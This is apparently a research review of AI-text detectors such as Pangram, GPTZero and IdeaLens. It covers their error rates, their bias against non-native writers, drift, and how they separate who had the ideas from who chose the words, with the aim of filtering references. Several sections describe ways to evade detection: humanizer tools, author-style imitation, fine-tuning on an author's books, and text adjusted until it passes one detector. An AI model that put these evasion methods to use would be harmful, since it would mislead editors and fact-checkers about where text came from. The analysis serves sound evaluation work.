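*Pangram 4 review* (Kharisma, 2026) gives further details from Pangram's documentation. The FPR comes from one million English texts in FineWeb, a public collection of web pages, and has a 95% confidence interval of 0.0032% to 0.0050%. At that rate, the detector flagged about 41 of the texts. The FNR comes from about 520,000 texts by 26 language models, of which the detector missed roughly 1,770. Kharisma runs the blog of a company that sells AI writing software and checks every draft with Pangram.

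The samples are large enough to keep chance error small, but they do not show how the detector performs on other kinds of text. Pangram's documentation lists several kinds that are outside the detector's main scope or on which it is more likely to make errors, including technical manuals, reference sections, templated writing and text dominated by mathematics. The detector does not accept texts of fewer than 50 words.

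Pangram 4 splits long documents into overlapping sections of 512 tokens, labels each token and then combines the labels. This affects its verdicts, and the company acknowledges that a passage sometimes gets a different verdict on its own than inside a longer document. Someone checking references should therefore decide in advance whether to test whole pages or only the passages that support a claim.

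The reported AUROC of 0.9916 is too low to be consistent with the two error rates. If a detector catches 99.66% of AI texts and flags almost no human ones, a random AI text will score above the threshold and a random human text below it at least 99.65% of the time, so the AUROC must be at least 0.9965. The reported figure must come from different texts or a different score, and the summary of the technical report does not specify which.

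Tests by other researchers support the low FPR more than the low FNR. Pangram 4 flagged two of the 20,100 pre-ChatGPT web pages that Visokay and colleagues tested. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) tested the slightly newer Pangram 4.1, which flagged no human documents but missed 3.3% of fully AI-written ones. That is nearly ten times the FNR in the company's test, but a detector with this FNR would still remove most AI text from a collection.

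### False positives before ChatGPT

*AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* measured false positives on a control set of essays written before ChatGPT's release. The essays came from applications to an American master's programme from 2020 to 2022, and most had 250 to 500 words. They are a useful test because they were private, so a detector's developers are unlikely to have trained it on them.

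GPTZero and Pangram can both label a text "AI", "human" or "mixed". The table shows how the FPR changes if a "mixed" verdict also counts as a flag. Each range covers the three years, and the GPTZero figures include only its high-confidence verdicts.

| Verdicts counted as flags | GPTZero, per essay | Pangram, per essay | GPTZero, per applicant | Pangram, per applicant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "AI" only | 0.1–0.3% | 0–0.1% | 0.5–1.4% | 0.2–0.5% |
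| "AI" or "mixed" | 0.6–1.0% | 1.4–2.8% | 2.9–4.3% | 6.3–11.9% |

Both detectors rarely labelled a human essay "AI", but counting "mixed" verdicts as false positives too raised Pangram's false positive rate more than tenfold. A filter meant to exclude partly AI-written pages will therefore wrongly exclude many more human-written ones.

The rates per applicant are higher because each applicant submitted at least five essays, and one flagged essay was enough to count the applicant as flagged. A filter that rejects a whole website after one flagged page would likewise have a higher FPR per site than per page. With an FPR of 2.8% per page and independent errors, a site with 20 human-written pages would have a 43% chance of at least one false flag.

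Stray text can also change a detector's result. Before running the detectors, the researchers removed headers, essay questions and formatting marks from the applications. This changed the label of 1,015 essays across all years, or 2.7%, and 865 of these changed from AI to non-AI. Web pages contain menus, captions and notices that could have a similar effect, so a filter should remove them first.

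Even a perfect result on a control archive leaves some doubt about the true FPR. In Epoch AI's test, Pangram flagged none of 495 human passages. If the true FPR is q and errors are independent, the chance of no flags in n texts is (1 − q)ⁿ. With n = 495, a detector with an FPR of about 0.6% would still have a 5% chance of flagging nothing.

A useful approximation is that zero errors in n texts rule out, with 95% confidence, any rate above 3/n.

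| Human texts with no false flags | Highest FPR still plausible |
|---|---|
| 91 | 3.2% |
| 495 | 0.6% |
| 1,992 | 0.15% |
| 73,000 | 0.0041% |

As Kharisma notes, none of the independent tests of earlier Pangram versions was nearly large enough to confirm a rate of 0.0041%. The Epoch AI sample may also provide less evidence than 495 independent passages would, because its 495 passages came from only 99 authors. If the detector flags either all of an author's passages or none of them, the sample effectively contains 99 independent results, and the true rate could be as high as 3%.

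A reference filter with a false positive rate of 0.6% would reject very few good sources, but if only 1% of the sources it checked were AI-generated, more than a third of those it flagged would be human-written.

### Writers with English as a second language

Early detectors were much less accurate on text by some groups of writers. *Who Wrote This?* describes a 2023 experiment in which Weixin Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 essays that non-native speakers had written for TOEFL, an English proficiency test. The average false positive rate was 61.3%. All seven detectors flagged 18 of the essays, and 89 were flagged by at least one. When the researchers had an AI system revise the essays, the average rate fell to 11.6%.

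Detectors that measure predictability can mistake non-native speakers' writing for AI text, probably because people with a smaller English vocabulary use more common words, which these detectors score as more likely to be AI-generated. A classifier can avoid this mistake if its training set includes enough writing by non-native speakers.

More recent results are much better. Masrour, Spero and colleagues (2026) report in *Pangram 3.3* that their detector flagged none of the same 91 essays. This is weak evidence by itself, because the sample is small and the essays have been public since 2023. The same document warns against using public test sets to measure current performance, since developers can easily train on them.

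The admissions essays provide a more independent test. In essays from before ChatGPT, the researchers found no evidence of a higher FPR for international applicants or for those who submitted TOEFL or IELTS scores. In 2025, GPTZero flagged at least one essay from 69.3% of international applicants and 38.6% of domestic ones. Bias against international applicants alone is unlikely to explain this gap, since it should have produced one before ChatGPT too. But people applying to a competitive master's programme probably write better English than most learners, so the FPR result may not extend to beginners.

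### Where detectors miss more AI text

In languages other than English, Pangram 4 is more likely to miss AI text than to wrongly flag human text, according to the company's own figures, reported by Kharisma. Its false negative rate is 0.34% for English, 0.89% for Spanish, 1.78% for French, 3.17% for Persian and 5.32% for Urdu, and averages 1.24% across 18 languages. The highest false positive rate in any of the 18 is 0.0361%, for Ukrainian.

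In the test by Visokay and colleagues, Pangram 4 missed 29.2% of non-English AI texts, and the open-source detector they used for most of their work missed 63.7%. The company and the researchers used different texts, which may explain much of the gap between the company's 1.24% and the researchers' 29.2%. The company's figure therefore may not apply to a new collection of non-English pages.

Detectors can fail temporarily when a new language model comes out. OpenAI released GPT-5.4 on March 5, 2026, and Ren and colleagues soon had it write abstracts of scientific papers. The detector Pangram labelled only 34% of them as fully or partly AI-written, although it caught nearly all the abstracts by older models. Around the same time, its developer reported that it caught 99.5% of GPT-5.4's texts. Ren and colleagues suggest that differences in prompts or text length could explain the gap.

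Pangram acknowledged in May that its detector had been labelling some text from the latest OpenAI and Anthropic models as human. An update that month greatly improved the results on GPT-5.4. For about ten weeks, a filter using Pangram could therefore have admitted many pages written by that model. Rechecking every accepted page with the updated detector would catch some of them.

Ren and colleagues also trained their own small classifiers on text from one language model and tested them on text from another. The classifiers usually detected at least 89% of sentences by the model they were trained on. But one trained on text from a Llama model detected only 55% of sentences by gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. RoBERTa's poor results in the study by Jabarian and Imas are a more extreme example, since it was trained on GPT-2 text and tested on text from models released years later.

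To reduce this problem, Ren and colleagues propose letting a detector adapt to the texts it receives. In one version, the software starts with some known human writing and a large batch of unlabelled texts. It looks for a rule that accepts all the known human texts and as few of the others as possible. Texts by the same language model tend to resemble each other, so the rule can separate them from the human ones. In the researchers' tests, adaptive detectors did about as well on an unfamiliar model as ordinary classifiers trained on that model's text, and sometimes better. The method could suit a reference filter that processes thousands of pages together, but it cannot judge a single page on its own.

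Mathematical writing is difficult to classify even with the latest commercial detector. Huang and colleagues took proofs and ordinary paragraphs from scientific papers submitted between 2019 and 2021. They removed one passage at a time, gave a language model the rest of the paper and asked it to write the missing passage in the same style. They tested detectors on the passages in LaTeX, the code mathematicians use to typeset papers, and on text extracted from the resulting PDFs.

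The table shows how often Pangram 4 caught passages written by five leading language models. The first row counts a passage as caught if Pangram 4 labeled it "AI" or "mixed." For the second row, the researchers chose a new threshold that gave a false positive rate of 0.1% on the human passages.

| Method | Proofs, PDF text | Proofs, LaTeX | Prose, PDF text | Prose, LaTeX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram 4's own labels | 32.4% | 36.3% | 69.4% | 79.7% |
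| New threshold | 65.6% | 87.5% | 87.1% | 90.8% |

Suppose 24% of the passages in a collection are AI-written. After filtering with Pangram 4's own labels, and assuming a negligible FPR, 18% of the remaining passages would be AI-written if the collection were proofs from PDFs, and 9% if it were prose. The prose result may matter more for a reference filter, because checkers are more likely to consult a paper's explanations than its proofs. However, it comes from only 500 pairs of passages, compared with 2,500 for the proof result.

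The threshold causes much of the problem. Pangram 4 often gave the AI-written proofs higher scores than the human-written ones, but not high enough to flag them. A checker could set a lower threshold for mathematical papers after testing it on human examples. Huang and colleagues chose their threshold using 3,000 human passages, where a false positive rate of 0.1% means three errors, so the exact improvement is uncertain.

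Extracting text from a PDF also destroys much of the formatting that shows how an author writes formulas. Huang and colleagues therefore trained a classifier, SnapJudge, to classify images of the page instead. It detected 91.8% of the proofs and 92.8% of the prose at a false positive rate of 0.1%. A smaller version detected about 81% of proofs by language models not included in its training data. These results suggest that AI-written mathematics differs from human-written mathematics, and that existing detectors had mainly lacked suitable training and input.

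### Why old writing cannot settle today's false positive rate

Control archives contain only old writing, but a filter must also classify new pages. People's vocabulary, subjects and style change over time, so a detector trained on older texts may misclassify newer human writing as AI-generated.

Ren and colleagues measured this effect by pretending that AI writing had become common after 2010. They trained small classifiers on human abstracts from 2010 and AI-written counterparts, then tested them on individual sentences from later years. All the human sentences were from 2020 or earlier, so the researchers knew that people had written them. The FPR rose from 14.1% on sentences from 2010 to 26.6% on those from 2020. A widely used method for estimating the share of AI text in a collection gave 2.3% for the 2010 abstracts and 15.1% for the 2020 abstracts, although the true share was practically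 zero in both years.

These small classifiers had far less training data than a commercial detector and judged one sentence at a time, so Pangram may drift more slowly. Pangram's estimate of the share of AI text in abstracts from 2025 was close to that of the researchers' adaptive method, while their ordinary classifiers found a much larger increase. This is some evidence that Pangram had stayed accurate despite the changes up to then, but nobody knew the true share in 2025.

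The admissions essays may show drift. The share that Pangram labelled "AI" or "mixed" rose from 1.4% in 2020 to 2.8% in 2022, more than chance would easily explain. The 2022 deadline was one day after ChatGPT's release, so few applicants could have used it. Applicants that year may have written differently from earlier ones or used other writing software, but the data do not show which.

Widespread AI use may speed up the change, because people who read a lot of AI writing may adopt its phrases. Testing a detector on a control archive does not measure how often it flags these people's writing, because the archive's writers had no such exposure to chatbots.

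Old texts can also make a detector look more accurate than it is. Developers train classifiers on human writing from before 2022, and they search large collections of it for false positives to correct. If a control archive comes from one of those collections, the developers may already have corrected the errors it would otherwise reveal. Huang and colleagues add that the results of a detector built on a language model may depend partly on whether a text was in that model's training data. Private archives such as the admissions essays reduce this risk, although they are just as old.

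A direct test would need recent texts that people definitely wrote without AI. The only way Ren and colleagues know to get such texts is to pay writers and make sure they do not use a chatbot. Commissioned writing may still differ from what people publish on their own. Even if a detector flagged none of 500 such texts, its true FPR on that kind of writing could still be about 0.6%.

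## Experiments with paraphrased and disguised AI text

Most tests on text of known origin use AI writing as the model produced it. AI text on the web may differ, because a user can ask a model to write like a particular author, train it on that author's books or have another program reword the output. Each of these can raise a detector's false negative rate (FNR), though the size of the increase varies widely between experiments.

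### Imitating an author on request

Epoch AI's test used 495 human passages of about 500 words each, from 99 authors split equally between blogs, fiction and scientific writing. Three language models (Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) each wrote two passages per author. One imitated the author's style, and the other answered a plain request on the same topic, such as "Write a short story about a lost dog". This gave 297 AI passages of each kind.

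Pangram missed none of the 297 passages written from a plain request, Originality.ai missed one and GPTZero missed two. The detectors did worse on the imitations, especially in scientific writing.

| Genre | Imitations | Missed by Pangram | Missed by GPTZero | Missed by Originality.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fiction | 99 | 1% | 2% | 5% |
| Blogs | 99 | 4% | 6% | 19% |
| Scientific writing | 99 | 25% | 24% | 29% |
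| All | 297 | 10% | 11% | 18% |

Scientific writing is also the genre that matters most to someone checking facts. If 24% of a collection of papers were AI imitations of this kind, a filter with an FNR of 25% and no false positives would reduce that share to 7%. The difference may arise because scientific prose follows strict conventions, which leave less room for a chatbot's usual style to show.

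The results also depended on which model wrote the passages. Pangram missed 16 of Gemini's 33 scientific imitations, but 5 of GPT-5.5's and 4 of Claude's. With so few passages, Pangram's true miss rate for Gemini could be anywhere from about 33% to 65%. Originality.ai missed GPT-5.5's imitations most often, 13 out of 33.

Epoch AI counted a "mixed" verdict as a miss, since a model had written the whole passage. Rejecting "mixed" texts too would have reduced the share of imitations missed from 10.1% to 6.1% with Pangram, and from 10.8% to 8.8% with GPTZero. It would have added no false positives in Epoch AI's test, because neither detector called any human passage "mixed". But on the admissions essays from before ChatGPT, the same change raised Pangram's false positive rate (FPR) more than tenfold.

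Epoch AI used Pangram 3.3.2, which differs from Pangram 3.3 only by minor updates. Masrour and colleagues report that Pangram 3.3 had a false negative rate of 0.00% on 48,443 AI-written academic texts. This result and Epoch AI's can both be right if Pangram's test set contains few imitations.

### Training a model on an author's books

Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, compared AI systems with 28 writers from leading American creative writing programmes. The writers and the AI systems wrote excerpts of up to 450 words in the style of award-winning authors. In one condition, three chatbots worked from instructions and sample excerpts. In the other, the researchers fine-tuned (further trained) a separate version of GPT-4o on the complete works of each of 30 authors.

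Pangram flagged 97% of the excerpts from the first condition but only 3% of those from the fine-tuned models. GPTZero flagged 91% of the first group and none of the second. Each of the 30 fine-tuned models contributed one excerpt, so Pangram's 3% is a single excerpt. The researchers counted a text as flagged only if it scored at least 0.9, and a lower threshold might have caught more.

The detectors in Epoch AI's test caught nearly all the imitations in literary prose, so a request to imitate an author evidently leaves traces that further training can remove. Clichés seem to be one of them. The expert readers tended to dislike excerpts with high detector scores, and the density of clichés accounted for 16% of this relationship in the chatbots' excerpts, but only about 1%, indistinguishable from zero, in the fine-tuned models' excerpts. Adding two other features of style raised the chatbots'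 figure to only 25%, so most of what the detectors and readers were both responding to remains unidentified.

Detectors may largely be picking up the results of the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. *Base Models Look Human To AI Detectors* (Xu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) found that GPTZero and Pangram often classify text as human when it comes from a model without this training, but not when it comes from the assistant version of the same model. Karr and colleagues found that abstracts with more long words and academic vocabulary tended to get higher scores, but this is only a modest correlation.

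These findings suggest that current detectors recognise the habits of current chatbots, and that machine-written text has no fixed signature. A filter could therefore miss a much larger share of AI text if AI companies changed how their assistants write, even if no one was trying to evade it. The fine-tuning results come from short literary excerpts, so they may not apply to references such as encyclopedia entries or news.

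### Edited and humanized abstracts

Karr and colleagues tested 642 abstracts of papers in chemistry, computer science, political science and theology, 306 of them from 2013–2015 and 336 from 2023–2025. They had Gemini 3 Flash produce three new versions of each:

- a rewrite based on the abstract alone, which the researchers call a light edit
- a rewrite based on the abstract and the full paper
- a new abstract based on the paper, without sight of the original

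They then ran every version through Undetectable AI, a commercial humanizer. The table shows the share of texts flagged, meaning those that scored at least 0.5.

| Text | Pangram, 2013–2015 | Pangram, 2023–2025 | GPTZero, 2013–2015 | GPTZero, 2023–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original abstract | 0% | 14.9% | 0% | 8.9% |
| Light edit | 64.4% | 80.1% | 37.6% | 48.5% |
| Rewrite using the paper | 80.1% | 82.1% | 45.4% | 51.2% |
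| New abstract | 97.4% | 97.3% | 84.3% | 85.1% |
| All three AI versions, humanized | 1.5% | 3.4% | 4.0% | 3.9% |

The light edits represent the kind of AI help that many institutions allow. They may be heavier than the name suggests, because the researchers asked for an abstract that sounded better and more human, and did not limit the changes to grammar.

Karr and colleagues warn against treating the table's two results, flagged light edits and missed disguised AI text, as errors of the same kind. Flagging a light edit is correct if the aim is to find AI wording, but a mistake if the aim is to find papers whose content came from AI. Reference filters are usually used for the second purpose, since a lightly edited abstract should still report what the human researchers found.

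Detectors that measure predictability can miss most human text that a model has rewritten. In tests for *ARB* (Perrone and Romano, 2026), a collection of matched texts, Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT caught 91–94% of the text that a model had generated directly, but only 15–31% of the human text that a model had rewritten. Both results used thresholds that allowed a false positive rate of 1%.

Humanizing cut Pangram's average score for the recent abstracts to between 0.03 and 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1, so a slightly lower threshold would have caught few of the missed texts. The humanizer also reduced the flags on recent original abstracts, from 14.9% to 3.3% for Pangram. Some of the abstracts no longer flagged may have contained AI wording that the humanizer hid, and others may have been false positives.

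Paraphrasing can also make detectors mistake human writing for AI text. *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026) describes a test of nine open detectors with thresholds set to flag 1% of ordinary human text. On paraphrased human text, the rate rose to 14% for Binoculars and 20% for another detector, but it did not rise for three of the nine. If a human author uses a paraphrasing tool, one filter may therefore reject a good article that another accepts.

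### Why reported detection rates disagree

According to The Decoder, Pangram says that Pangram 4 catches 98.83% of AI text from 13 common humanizers, which is very different from the figure Karr and colleagues found for humanized text. The results of other tests also differ widely, as the table shows.

| Who ran the test | Humanizers | Humanized text caught by Pangram | Humanized text caught by GPTZero |
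|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram, around January 2025 | 19 | 93.7% | 34.5% |
| GPTZero | 12 or more | 50.2% | 93.5% |
| Jabarian and Imas | 1 | at least 95% | 23–74% |
| Karr and colleagues | 1 | 1.5–3.4% | 3.9–4.0% |

The first row comes from Pangram's announcement of a detector retrained on humanized text. *DAMAGE* (Masrour, Emi and Spero, 2025) describes the company's research behind that detector. The second row comes from *Detecting AI-Humanized Text*, Thomas's article for GPTZero, which reports a test on 1,000 humanized texts. Each company's own detector scored highest in its test, and the two winning scores are almost identical.

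Each company could have gotten such a result without cheating. Each chose its own humanizers and source texts and could train its detector on the output of similar tools, while its competitor may have prepared for different ones. The two tests also used different versions of both detectors. Neither company chose the texts in the studies by Jabarian and Imas and by Karr and colleagues, but each study used only one humanizer, and the two reached opposite conclusions about Pangram.

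#### Detector versions

Retraining can make a detector much better at catching humanized text. On the texts in Pangram's early test, adding humanized examples to the training data raised the share that the detector caught from 73.1% to 93.7%.

Pangram says that Pangram 3.2 detects four times as many of the humanized texts in the company's internal set as Pangram 3 did. Pangram 3 must therefore have caught at most 25% of them, even though an earlier version had caught 93.7% of an earlier set. Presumably the humanizers had improved, or the company had chosen harder examples.

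Karr and colleagues tested Pangram 3.2, which already had this improvement. The company released two more major versions by July 2026 and reports that both do better on humanized text. Running the same humanized abstracts through Pangram 4 would show how much of the gap comes from using the older version.

#### Length and genre

The abstracts were fairly short, averaging about 180 words before humanizing and 229 afterwards, but length alone is unlikely to explain the misses. Pangram caught 97% of the new abstracts before they were humanized. It also performed well on humanized product reviews in the test by Jabarian and Imas, even though the human reviews on which these were based averaged only 80 words.

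Genre could matter more. The detectors in Epoch AI's test also did worst on scientific writing, and Jabarian and Imas included no research papers. But genre cannot be the whole explanation either, because Pangram succeeded with the abstracts before they were humanized. Scientific prose may have fewer signs of AI to begin with, so a humanizer has less to remove.

#### The choice of humanizer

Pangram 4 caught 98.83% of the texts from the 13 humanizers and missed 1.17%. If each humanizer supplied the same number of texts and all the misses came from one of them, Pangram 4 missed about 15% of that humanizer's texts (13 × 1.17%) and caught about 85%. On that assumption, none of the 13 could have had a result as bad as the one in Karr and colleagues' test. Either the humanizer that Karr and colleagues used was not among the 13, or Pangram 4 handles it far better, or the company's test used easier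 texts.

There is some evidence that the same humanizer is worse at evading detectors in other tests. *Humanized but Still True?* (Wang, Zhu and Chen, 2026) used texts from a public leaderboard that runs commercial humanizers every month and submits the results to seven commercial detectors. In October 2026, the detectors gave Undetectable AI's texts an average score of 0.13, where 1 means certainly human. The source texts were essays, blog posts, emails, advertising and news, not scientific abstracts, and the humanizer may have changed since Karr and colleagues used it.

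#### Text disguised for a particular detector

Tests on popular humanizers show how well a detector handles tools its developers could have studied. Ren and colleagues disguised AI-written abstracts specifically to get past Pangram, and the share it detected fell from 96% to 27%. The researchers point out that a detector's developers always release a fixed program first, and anyone can then adjust their text until it passes.

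In a simulated contest over three rounds, the researchers retrained an ordinary classifier on the disguised text after each round, but it still caught only 49% of the newly disguised text at the end. The adaptive detector they propose for large batches of texts caught 99%.

### Catching more at the cost of good sources

A detector that wrongly flags more human text may still suit a filter if losing some human pages is acceptable. Karr and colleagues also asked a general-purpose language model, GPT-5 Nano, to judge the abstracts. It missed 30.5% of the humanized AI versions of the older abstracts, compared with 98.5% for Pangram, but it also flagged 46.7% of the human originals from those years.

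If 24% of a collection were humanized AI text, a filter with these error rates would reduce that share to about 15%, but it would also remove nearly half of the human-written pages. For most questions, that loss would outweigh the benefit.

Wang and colleagues got better results from Jev, a model designed to choose between options and give a probability for each. They took 92 passages from US federal agencies, had language models rewrite them in a stereotypical AI style and put the rewrites through an open humanizer. Jev flagged 80% of the humanized texts and 24% of the human originals. At these rates, removing every flagged text would reduce the humanized share of a collection from 24% to about 8%. The estimate comes from a single genre, and some of the recent "human" originals may have been written with AI help.

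In the same experiment, humanizing the rewrites weakened one detector and improved two others. Jev's AUROC, the chance that it ranks an AI text above a human one, fell from 0.94 to 0.86. The AUROCs of Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT rose from about 0.55, little better than guessing, to between 0.65 and 0.69. On the passages from 2026, those two did worse than guessing, with AUROCs of 0.37 and 0.39. Averaging the scores of several detectors may not help if some of them tend to rate human text as more likely to be AI.

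### What humanizers do to facts

Makers of humanizers have more reason to test whether the output passes as human than whether it is still true. Wang and colleagues therefore compared 33 AI-written texts from the leaderboard with the versions produced by 11 commercial humanizers. A program listed the numbers, dates, names of people and organisations, and quoted phrases in each original text, then looked for them in the humanized version.

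Twenty of the 33 sources contained at least one such detail. Each of the 11 humanizers changed or dropped a detail in 35% to 65% of those 20 sources. The totals for all the humanizers are as follows.

| Type of detail | Comparisons | Changed or missing |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers and dates | 616 | 12% |
| Names | 253 | 14% |
| Quoted phrases | 165 | 90% |

Humanizers damage quotations most because they reword text, and quotations must stay word for word. Many of these changes were harmless, though, because only 6 of the 15 quoted phrases in the sources were statements by named people. Most of the others were sample phrases, such as ways to ask a manager for a promotion. The 11 humanizers changed numbers or names in 11% to 58% of documents, and 10 of them did so in at least 20%.

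These rates are rough because they come from only 20 documents per humanizer. The program also makes mistakes. A second AI system reviewed 31 of the changes the program had reported and agreed with 26. The program also misses changes in meaning when the original number still appears somewhere in the text. One humanizer turned advice to rest two or three days before an event into advice to take it easy the day before, and the program counted the number as preserved because a 2 appeared elsewhere. Tom's Guide's *I tested popular AI humanizers — and they made my writing much worse* has a similar example, in which a sentence about when people domesticated dogs became one about when dogs "were around".

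AI text can apparently pass as human without becoming inaccurate. Wang and colleagues found no reliable relationship between how well a humanizer preserved details and how human its output looked to detectors. The humanizer Undetectable AI altered 55% of the documents, yet detectors usually recognised its output. The humanizer with the most human-looking output altered 65%. The open humanizer that Wang and colleagues ran on federal texts kept at least 97% of numbers and names. Ren and colleagues also report that their disguised abstracts generally preserved the content.

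Even so, a detector can lower the average accuracy of the AI text left in a collection, because it removes the plain AI text and leaves the humanized text. Suppose that 2,400 of 10,000 pages are AI-written and that 240 of those have been through a humanizer. A filter that misses 0.34% of the plain AI pages and 96% of the humanized ones would let through about 7 plain pages and 230 humanized ones. Filtering would therefore raise the humanized share of the AI text from 10% to 97%. The median humanizer in the audit changed a number or name in 26% of documents, and at that rate about 60 of the 230 pages would contain such a change.

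A checker may notice some of these new errors, because the AI system under test is unlikely to make the same ones. But if the system gives the right date and a humanized page gives the wrong one, the checker may mark the correct answer as false. Errors in the original AI draft are harder to notice, because the system may make them too and a humanizer probably keeps wrong figures as often as right ones.

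## Experiments on text written by people and AI together

On August 24, 2026, the *Wall Street Journal* published an opinion column under the name of the investor Stanley Druckenmiller. It criticised the US Treasury for buying back long-term government bonds to push down interest rates. Pangram's detector classified the whole column as AI-generated, and Druckenmiller readily confirmed that he had used AI. Rajendhran, Choi and colleagues (2026) report in *IdeaLens* that Paul Gigot, the editor of the newspaper's opinion pages, defended the column by saying that what matters is whether a column "reflects an author's original argument".

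Other editors apply a stricter standard than Gigot's, which covers only the thoughts in a piece. PJ Media's *AI Can Write the Manual. Should It Write the Column?* (2026) quotes Matthew Fleischer of the *San Francisco Chronicle*, who said that readers are paying for "the words and thoughts of human beings".

A detector like Pangram classifies text by prose provenance, meaning who chose the words. Gigot's defence depends on idea provenance, meaning who decided what the text says, including its claims, events and order. The words and the ideas can each come from a person or an AI, which gives four cases.

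| | Human prose | AI prose |
|---|---|---|
| **Human ideas** | A reporter investigates a story and writes it up | A chatbot rewrites a scientist's draft |
| **AI ideas** | A blogger retells a chatbot's answer in her own words | A chatbot writes an article from a one-line request |

For someone checking facts, the ideas usually matter more, because a chatbot's mistake survives when a person rewords it.

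### How IdeaLens separates ideas from wording

Rajendhran and colleagues built a detector, IdeaLens, that tries to judge the source of a text's ideas whoever wrote the prose. It works in three steps:

1. A language model sorts the text into one of eight formats, such as news article or personal blog.
2. The model reduces the text to an outline. Each item has a role, such as "evidence" or "rebuttal", and a short description of what the text says at that point. Druckenmiller's column became 17 items, one of which lists the figures it gives for inflation, unemployment and the national debt.
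3. A classifier reads the outline and estimates the probability that the ideas came from AI. It flags the text if the estimate is above 86.3%.

Nobody has a large collection of texts labelled by who had the ideas, so the researchers trained the classifier on about 842,000 web pages that Pangram had labelled as entirely human or entirely AI. They assumed that the ideas and words of such a page usually have the same source.

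An outline can copy phrases from the original text, and the classifier might have learned to recognise them, so the researchers had a language model paraphrase every outline used for training. Pangram 4 then found almost no human writing even in outlines of human-written pages, but IdeaLens could still distinguish these from outlines of AI pages, with an AUROC of 0.995.

They trained a second classifier, ProseLens, on the full text of the same pages, with the same labels. Any difference between the two classifiers must come from replacing the text with an outline.

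IdeaLens relies mainly on the content of the items. Its AUROC stayed at 0.993 when the researchers removed the roles or shuffled the items, but fell to 0.601 when they left only the roles. Human-written texts more often contain details that affect the conclusion. In one camera review, for example, the writer complains that the memory card is out of reach when the camera is on a tripod. The praise in an AI-written review of a speaker, "premium audio fidelity", could describe almost any speaker. AI texts also tend to leave out drawbacks and contain claims that are stronger than their evidence supports.

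These features are typical of AI content, but they don't show who thought of it. IdeaLens could wrongly flag a person who writes in generalities and might miss AI content if the user asked the chatbot for specific details and drawbacks.

### AI writing from human plans

The researchers tested IdeaLens on human ideas in AI prose by having language models write new versions of 237 web pages labelled as human-written. They gave the models progressively more of the original page in the prompts. The table shows the share of new versions that each detector flagged.

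| What the model received | IdeaLens | Pangram 4 |
|---|---|---|
| The topic | 94.9% | 100% |
| The genre, audience and tone as well | 91.1% | 100% |
| The main themes as well | 86.1% | 100% |
| The order of the roles as well | 78.9% | 99.6% |
| The themes and a full outline | 23.6% | 98.3% |
| A full outline and an instruction to add nothing | 6.8% | 92.4% |

Detailed prompts alone do not explain the drop. When the original pages were AI-written, IdeaLens flagged at least 96.6% of the new versions at every level of detail.

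The last row may make IdeaLens look somewhat better than it is. The prompt contained the same kind of outline that IdeaLens extracts, so outlining the new text recovered nearly all of the original items. People who use chatbots to write probably supply rougher notes and leave more for the model to fill in.

Pangram 4 flags nearly all AI prose that follows a complete human plan, so Pangram's score of 100% for Druckenmiller's column cannot show that he outsourced his thinking as well as his writing. Dossier's *The Wall Street Slop Journal* draws that conclusion, citing the score to argue that he must have typed in a prompt and published what came out.

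IdeaLens, which is more relevant, gave a 98.3% probability that the column's ideas came from AI. This supports Dossier's view, though the researchers stress that the result is a model's prediction and not direct evidence of how he wrote the column.

Gigot and Dossier could both be partly right. IdeaLens flagged 86% of the texts that took their themes from a person's page and everything else from a model. Druckenmiller may likewise have supplied the column's opinion, which Dossier accepts that he holds, while a chatbot chose the figures and historical comparisons. The column would then express his genuine opinion but be a poor reference for those figures. Chat logs could show who contributed what, but Gigot provided none.

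PJ Media describes a check by the news site New York Focus, in which Pangram found AI text in 28 of 54 opinion pieces by New York politicians. Nine politicians acknowledged that they or a co-author had used AI, in 10 pieces altogether, but readers still do not know who came up with the arguments in those pieces.

### Human writing from AI plans

Texts that express AI ideas in human prose are harder to study because people have to write them. Rajendhran and colleagues had a language model write 50 stories of about 500 words each and reduced each story to an outline. Seventeen computer science students and academics then wrote new stories from the outlines without seeing the originals. They wrote in person, which made it harder for them to secretly use a chatbot.

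IdeaLens flagged 34 of the 50 human-written stories (68%), and Pangram 4 flagged 4 (8%). On the AI-written originals, IdeaLens flagged 48 and Pangram 4 flagged all 50. Pangram was right to pass most of the human-written stories, since it is designed to assess wording. The researchers suspect that its four flags were caused by names that language models often use, such as "Mara" and "Bellweather", which the writers had taken from the outlines.

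Some of IdeaLens's 16 misses may be reasonable too. On average, about 20% of a new story's content was not in the outline, and the missed stories tended to include events or details the writer had invented.

IdeaLens also used names as a clue. When the researchers replaced the names of characters and places with common American ones, its average estimate that the ideas came from AI fell from 79.8% to 69.4%. A person retelling a chatbot's answer about real events would use real names, so IdeaLens would not have this clue.

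The sample is too small to give a precise detection rate. The 95% confidence interval for the 68% runs from 54% to 79%, and the true uncertainty is probably larger, because each person wrote roughly three stories and stories by the same person may be similar. All the stories are fiction, so the result does not show how well IdeaLens would detect a news article or encyclopedia entry that a person wrote from a chatbot's answer.

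The training labels borrowed from Pangram are another weakness. Pangram may have labelled a scientist's article as AI if a chatbot had polished it, even though the ideas were human, and it probably labelled a blogger's retelling of a chatbot's answer as human. Both mistakes train the classifier to detect who wrote the prose instead of who supplied the ideas. The researchers discarded pages labelled "mixed" to reduce the problem, but they did not measure how much error remained.

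IdeaLens and Pangram disagree so strongly on mixed texts that IdeaLens clearly did not just learn to copy Pangram. But its accuracy on other pages labeled by Pangram is weak evidence, because those labels contain the same kinds of mistake. A control archive of web pages from 2019 is a better test of false positives, and IdeaLens flagged only one of about 10,000 pages.

Two further problems would affect anyone using it as a filter:

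- **New language models.** IdeaLens caught 97% of the stories by five older models, but only 51% to 79% of those by four models released after its training data was collected.
- **Unstable outlines.** The outline differs slightly each time. When the researchers repeated the process five times, 94% of randomly chosen texts got the same verdict every time. Among texts close to the threshold, only 52.5% did.

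### General-purpose models as judges

A checker may not need a specialised detector. *Frontier models need only one text*, published in November 2026, tested ordinary language models by giving them one document at a time and a single prompt, with no examples or web access. The prompt asked the model to estimate separately, from 0 to 1, how much of the document's ideas and how much of its prose came from AI. An estimate of 0.5 or more counted as a judgement that the ideas or prose were AI-generated.

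Ten models judged 36,427 documents from 24 datasets. The table shows how often three of the best models and two trained detectors were right.

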